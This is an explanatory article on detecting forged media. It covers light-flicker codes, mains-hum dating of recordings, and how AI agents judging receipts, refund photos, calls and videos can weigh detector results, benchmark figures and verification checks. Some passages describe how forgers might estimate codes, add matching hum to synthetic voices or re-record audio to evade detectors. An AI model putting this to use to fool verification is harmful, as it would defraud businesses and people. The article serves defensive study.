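Recolouring a badge, for instance, can leave the code in place at exactly the strength it would have if the badge were simply lighter or darker. Michael and colleagues call this a reflectance-only edit.

A forger who knows about the method can try to estimate the code from a genuine video of the event. Several such attempts left visible errors in the researchers' tests, but the researchers don't claim that every attempt will. The code is less secure than a private key because every video filmed in the room contains a noisy copy of it. Even a forger who knew the code exactly would have to create consistent lighting for each coded lamp, which is harder than faking an ordinary video.

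The flicker should also help detect some recaptures. A screen produces its own light, so a picture shown on one in the room would mostly fail to follow the lamps' flicker. A printed photo would still follow it, because the photo reflects the lamps' light. If someone films a genuine coded video from a screen elsewhere, the copy may keep the original code, which would correctly date the original event but not the copy.

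Only the venue has to adopt the system, so it is practical for press conferences but useless for footage from an ordinary street. The code can also reveal where and when anybody in the room was filming, including someone who leaked a video of a private meeting. Michael and colleagues leave open how to control access to the codes. If a politician's staff held them, the public would have to trust those staff when they called an embarrassing video fake.

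### Mains hum and the grid's log

The power grid adds a time pattern to many recordings, but the pattern is not secret. Mains electricity completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The exact frequency drifts, usually by a few hundredths of a hertz, because generators slow down slightly when demand exceeds supply and speed up when supply exceeds demand. All generators on a connected grid run in step, so the drift is almost the same across it at any moment.

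A recorder can pick up this frequency as a faint hum, either through its electronics or from the sound of appliances. To date a recording, the examiner isolates the hum and measures its frequency every second or so. The result is a series $f$. The examiner then compares it with a continuous log $g$ of the same grid, trying every possible starting time:

$$\hat t = \arg\max_t\; \mathrm{corr}\big(f,\; g_t\big)$$

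where $g_t$ is the stretch of the log that begins at time $t$. Correlation compares the shapes of the two curves and ignores a constant difference between them. This matters because a recorder's clock is never perfect. If it is wrong by 50 parts in a million, the measured hum shifts by 0.0025 hertz.

The recording has to be long enough for its hum pattern to be distinctive. If each minute of hum could follow any of four equally likely patterns (an invented simplification), ten minutes would allow about a million combinations. A year's log has 31.5 million possible starting seconds, so searching all of it would turn up about 30 matches by chance. Fifteen minutes would allow about a billion combinations, reducing the expected number of chance matches to 0.03. Testing a claimed time is much easier than finding an unknown one. If a witness says exactly when the recording began, even a ten-minute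 recording would match the log at that time by chance only about once in a million times.

Hum can also expose edits. If someone removes a passage, the measured frequency may jump, and the smooth wave of the hum usually breaks at the join. A cut that removes a whole number of cycles leaves no break, but if the missing passage is long, the frequencies before and after it won't fit one continuous stretch of the log.

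Replay may add a second hum. If the original contains a hum at 50.01 hertz and the room where someone plays it back adds another at 49.98, the two drift in and out of step every $1/0.03$, or about 33, seconds. The combined hum grows and fades as they do. An examiner may be able to separate them if the recording is long enough and neither hum is too faint.

Forging a hum requires no secret information, because anyone can measure the grid's frequency at a wall socket, and some grid operators publish it. If a log exists for a past date, a forger can add a matching hum to a synthetic voice. To redate a genuine recording, the forger also has to remove the old hum, which is harder to do cleanly because hum also appears at multiples of the mains frequency. If a 50-hertz grid runs 0.02 hertz fast, the hum near 100 hertz should be 0.04 hertz too high and the hum near 150 hertz should be 0.06 hertz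 too high. An examiner can look for traces that don't fit this pattern, but a careful forger can make them all fit.

However, the forger can't know the grid's future frequency, so a convincing match shows that nobody could have completed the file before the matching time. If a trusted service also time-stamps the file five minutes later, the forger had only those five minutes to add the hum. Apple's pair of time-stamps limits the time of capture in much the same way. Matching the hum gives no protection during a live call, because the forger can measure the grid and add the hum in real time.

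The method is most useful for old recordings and careless edits because it requires nothing from the person who made the recording, but somebody must have kept a log of the right grid's frequency. A missing hum is weak evidence of forgery, since many genuine recordings contain no usable hum, for example because they were made outdoors on a battery-powered device. Telephone systems also often remove low frequencies, although some of the hum's higher multiples may survive.

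That lack of cooperation is also a privacy problem. An anonymous source may remove the names, location and date from a file and still leave enough hum for someone to work out when it was recorded and on which grid. Mains-powered lights can reveal the same information in a silent video, because many of them flicker at twice the mains frequency.

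## What should an AI agent make of a picture, call or video it receives?

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for instance by approving an expense claim, refunding a customer or opening an account. It often has to act on a photo, phone call or video from a stranger. The agent usually has only a copy, with no raw sensor data and no view of the scene, while a forensic examiner can ask for the original file and the phone that supposedly made it.

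### What survives the journey

A messaging app may recompress a photo before it reaches an AI agent. Other software then decodes the photo into pixels and often shrinks it to fit the model's input. If a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is shrunk to 1,000 by 750 by averaging, each new pixel is the average of 16 old ones. The demosaicing pattern, which repeats every two pixels, disappears. PRNU and random noise both fall to about a quarter of their strength, so their ratio stays the same, but only a sixteenth of the pixels remain. As a result, a camera match that scored a PCE of 2,000 would score about 125, and compression could lower it further. The agent also rarely has a camera fingerprint to compare with the photo.

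Coarser marks survive shrinking better. Moiré bands that repeated every 21 pixels now repeat every 5, and reflections, screen edges and inconsistent shadows are still visible, so most of the remaining evidence is in what the picture shows. Software that passes only pixels to the model also drops any provenance signature, so the agent should have a tool check the original file first.

A traditional telephone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz. This range preserves the words, the rhythm and the main resonances of the throat, but cuts out the low thump of breath and any high-frequency traces of a vocoder. The leading detectors from the ASVspoof 5 challenge did much worse on telephone speech than on the challenge's own data.

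An agent may look at only one frame of a video per second, which is too few to measure a pulse. Measuring a repeating change takes more than two frames per cycle, and a heart at 72 beats per minute beats 1.2 times a second. At one frame per second, that pulse would look like a change that repeats every five seconds. The agent would also miss the fast flicker that many "pulse" detectors actually respond to.

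### Receipts, refunds and cloned voices

Fake receipts are the best-documented case. Emburse, which sells expense software, reports in *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) that 40% of US employees have used AI to make one. In the UK, the figure is 29%, which includes people who altered a real receipt, according to Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* (2026). Gaetano's *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (2026) reports that AI has become the most common way to fake receipts, ahead of templates from dubious websites.

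Emburse has a commercial interest in the problem, and its figures are for people rather than receipts. If every employee submitted 100 receipts and 40% of employees included one fake, only 0.4% of the receipts would be fake.

Customers have also allegedly used AI-altered pictures of rotten or broken goods to get refunds, according to 2025 press reports cited in *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026). The shopping platforms said they couldn't tell whether AI had made the pictures. The paper also cites a case in which a California court rejected an AI-generated video of a real witness and penalised its submission.

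Identity documents may be harder to fake well. Vinogradov (2026) found in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that publicly available generators imitate a document's general appearance but not its structural and forensic details. But an agent that receives a small, compressed copy may be unable to check those details.

How well a detector identifies cloned voices depends heavily on the cloning system. In *RVCBench* (2026), one detector had an equal error rate of 0% on speech from one system and 57% on speech from another. A second detector's rate ranged from 1% to 29%. An agent that answers a call doesn't know which system, if any, produced the voice.

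### Asking a general-purpose model

The simplest check is to ask the model itself whether a picture is real. Tan and colleagues tried this with 200 genuine photos and 1,200 generated counterparts of the kind people submit in disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, used 79 fakes and 21 genuine pictures, which they chose to be difficult and most of which were no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. *Perception, Verdict, and Evolution* (2026) reports results on Chameleon, a collection of especially convincing fakes.

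The last column below assumes that 1% of incoming pictures are fake.

| Model | Test | Genuine pictures cleared | Fakes recognised | Chance that a cleared picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four models | Dispute photos, hardest generator | 100% | 6% | 0.94% |
| GPT | VendorBench-100 | 90% | 23% | 0.85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | VendorBench-100 | 100% | 35% | 0.65% |
| Gemini | VendorBench-100 | 95% | 52% | 0.51% |
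| GPT-5 | Chameleon | 93% | 68% | 0.35% |

An answer of "real" is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine. In the first row, it lowers the chance of a fake only from 1% to 0.94%. An answer of "fake" may be stronger evidence, since these models rarely flag genuine pictures. But a model that cleared all 21 genuine pictures in *VendorBench-100* could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 13%, and another model in that test, GLM-5.2, flagged every genuine picture. Newer models may detect fakes better, but newer generators may also make fakes that are harder to detect. GPT-5.6 Luna still missed nearly a third of the unaltered fakes in the *WildFakeToolBench* test by Li and colleagues.

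*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) tested how well six models could tell real faces from generated ones. The best, GPT-5.2, was right 79% of the time. On faces from Gemini 3, the six averaged 50%, the same as guessing. The study also showed the models one real and one generated face and asked which was generated. When the fake came from Gemini 3, GPT-4o chose correctly only 26% of the time and Gemini 2.5 only 21%, so both could evidently detect a difference but usually mistook the real photograph for the fake.

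Videos can mislead chatbots too. In a test by the news-rating company NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (*AI Fools Itself*, 2026) made 20 videos of false stories with OpenAI's Sora, removed the visible watermarks, and asked Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini two questions about each video. Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. In at most 13% of the tests, the chatbots said that they couldn't detect AI-generated content. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't do this. The test included no genuine videos, so it didn't measure how often the chatbots mistake genuine videos for AI-generated ones.

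Tan and colleagues found that the four models' errors were strongly correlated, so asking a second model adds less than it seems to. People's errors were largely unrelated to the models', so a human reviewer can catch some of the models' mistakes. But the 136 people in the study were right only 65% of the time, and did no better than chance on output from the two strongest generators. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) found that the best commercial models beat the best individual human expert at telling real pictures from fakes.

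### Do forensic tools help?

Tools can help, but an agent has to learn how to use them. In *FACT*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 five existing detectors and eight simpler measurements, such as noise residuals and compression statistics. The model wrote and revised instructions for using them, and the researchers kept a revision only if it improved accuracy on separate pictures. They then trained a much smaller model to follow the same procedure and to decide after each result whether to run another tool or answer.

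| Method | Accuracy on a mixed collection | Accuracy on nine new generators |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 87.9% | 50.8% |
| Best single detector for each collection | 78.6% | 76.9% |
| Majority vote of the five detectors | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with tools and instructions | 89.4% | 75.1% |
| Small trained agent | 91.4% | 82.4% |

On the new generators, the tools raised GPT-5.1's score by 24 percentage points, but it still did no better than a simple vote among the detectors. The small agent beat both, so training it to weigh the evidence was worthwhile. Some of the agent's accuracy may come from recognising which collection an image belongs to, because the genuine photographs came from four older research datasets while the fakes were recent.

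A poor detection tool adds little to an agent's accuracy. In *Perception, Verdict, and Evolution*, giving an agent the detector NPR raised its accuracy on the Chameleon collection only from 72.4% to 73.0%. NPR alone had recognised less than 2% of the fakes in that collection.

The same paper examined 5,146 mistakes its agent made on another collection. In 1,450 of them, the agent's first answer was right, but it changed that answer after a second look, nearly always from "fake" to "real". Second looks may still have helped overall, because this analysis doesn't count the mistakes they corrected. The agent's average stated confidence in its wrong answers was 96%, so high confidence is a poor reason to skip further checks.

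### What a flag means when 1% are fake

When fakes are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent receives 10,000 voice recordings, 100 of them fake. The table uses the equal error rates that Müller and colleagues measured for one detector, 4.7% on original files and 18.2% on re-recordings.

| | Error rate of 4.7% | Error rate of 18.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 95 | 82 |
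| Genuine recordings flagged | 465 | 1,802 |
| Chance that a flagged recording is fake | 17% | 4% |
| Chance that an unflagged recording is fake | 0.05% | 0.2% |

This assumes that the operator resets the threshold in each case to make the two error rates equal. An agent can't do that for each call, because it doesn't know whether someone has re-recorded the voice. At a fixed threshold, replay mainly makes the detector miss fakes. Averaged over the four speech generators, the share of fakes that escape rises from 9% to 45%, and the chance that a flagged recording is fake falls from 35% to 19%.

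The assumed 1% share of fakes matters as much as the detector. If 30% of recordings were fake, a recording flagged by the better detector would have a 90% chance of being fake. An operator should therefore estimate how common fakes are in the material it receives, for example by thoroughly investigating a random sample.

A detector's default threshold also needs checking. In *VendorBench-100*, the commercial service Hive ranked a random fake above a random genuine picture 90% of the time, but at its default threshold it flagged only 30% of fakes. Deshmukh and colleagues found the same problem in several other detectors. Calibrating the scores on pictures of known origin can correct this.

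### When to accept, refuse or check

An agent can accept a claim, refuse it, or check further. If $p$ is the probability that the recording is fake, the expected costs are

$$\text{accept: } pL \qquad \text{refuse: } (1-p)R \qquad \text{check: } V$$

Here $L$ is the loss from accepting a fake, $R$ is the harm of refusing an honest person, and $V$ is the cost of a conclusive check. The next table uses the better detector and invented values of $60 for $R$ and $5 for $V$.

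| Request | Chance of a fake | Accept | Refuse | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 refund, flagged | 17% | $3.40 | $50 | $5 |
| $2,000 claim, not flagged | 0.05% | $1 | $60 | $5 |
| $2,000 claim, flagged | 17% | $340 | $50 | $5 |
| $200,000 transfer, not flagged | 0.05% | $100 | $60 | $5 |

The cheapest choice is to pay the small refund despite the flag, check the $2,000 claim only if the detector flags it, and check the large transfer even if nothing looks wrong. The agent needs more proof when an error would do more harm, and the score alone never justifies a refusal in these examples. Fraudsters may notice that small claims always succeed and send more of them, so the agent should also look for repeated claims from the same account.

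The best check is usually a second channel that the sender doesn't control. For a receipt, this could be the card transaction or the merchant's own record. For an urgent call from a manager, the agent can call back on a number already on file, not one the caller provides. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact advises people verifying pictures or videos to look beyond chatbots for credible primary sources.

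The agent has to retrieve that second source, not just assert that it exists. When NewsGuard tested ChatGPT and Gemini with a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old, both said the event matched, or had been confirmed by, news sources. A system can guard against this by requiring a link to an actual record before the agent treats a claim as confirmed.

The agent can also ask for a fresh capture, such as a photo of the damaged item from a new angle next to an object the agent chooses. A forger then has to produce a new picture consistent with the first, ideally under a short deadline. This works better through an app that controls the camera than through an upload form, which accepts any file. It is less useful for a receipt, because the sender can photograph a fake on a screen. The networks that Vinogradov tested on such photos ranged from useless to moderately good.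 An honest customer may also be unable to comply because they have thrown the item away.

### Careless fraud and honest people

Detectors that need little computing power can be useful because many fraudsters make little effort to disguise a fake. They may send a generator's output straight to an expense system without adding camera noise or photographing the picture on a screen. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a specialised detector that was 96% accurate on a test of pictures from GPT-Image-2, a recent generator. An agent can run such a detector on every upload and keep the slower checks for the pictures it flags.

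Fakes are harder to detect among photographs of documents than among ordinary photographs. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on both kinds of picture, using the same generators for each. The documents included books, receipts and tickets. With each threshold set so that 5% of genuine pictures would be wrongly flagged as fake, the best detector caught 73% of fakes among ordinary pictures but 59% among documents. Much of the evidence was in areas dense with text, so a detector that examines only the centre of the page can miss it.

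If 100 of 10,000 documents were fake, that detector would flag 59 of the fakes and 495 genuine documents. Using it is worthwhile if a flag only prompts the agent to look up a card transaction. If the system automatically refuses flagged documents, it turns away more than eight honest people for every fake it stops.

The same people may also be refused repeatedly. If someone's phone or messaging app compresses speech with a neural codec, a detector may classify their voice as synthetic on every call, so trying again won't help. Salamon and colleagues warn that unbalanced collections of faces can lead to more false alarms for under-represented groups. An operator can check for this by comparing false-alarm rates between devices and groups of users. The operator should also give anyone the agent refuses another way to prove their claim, and let them appeal to a person who can see evidence other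 than the detector's score.
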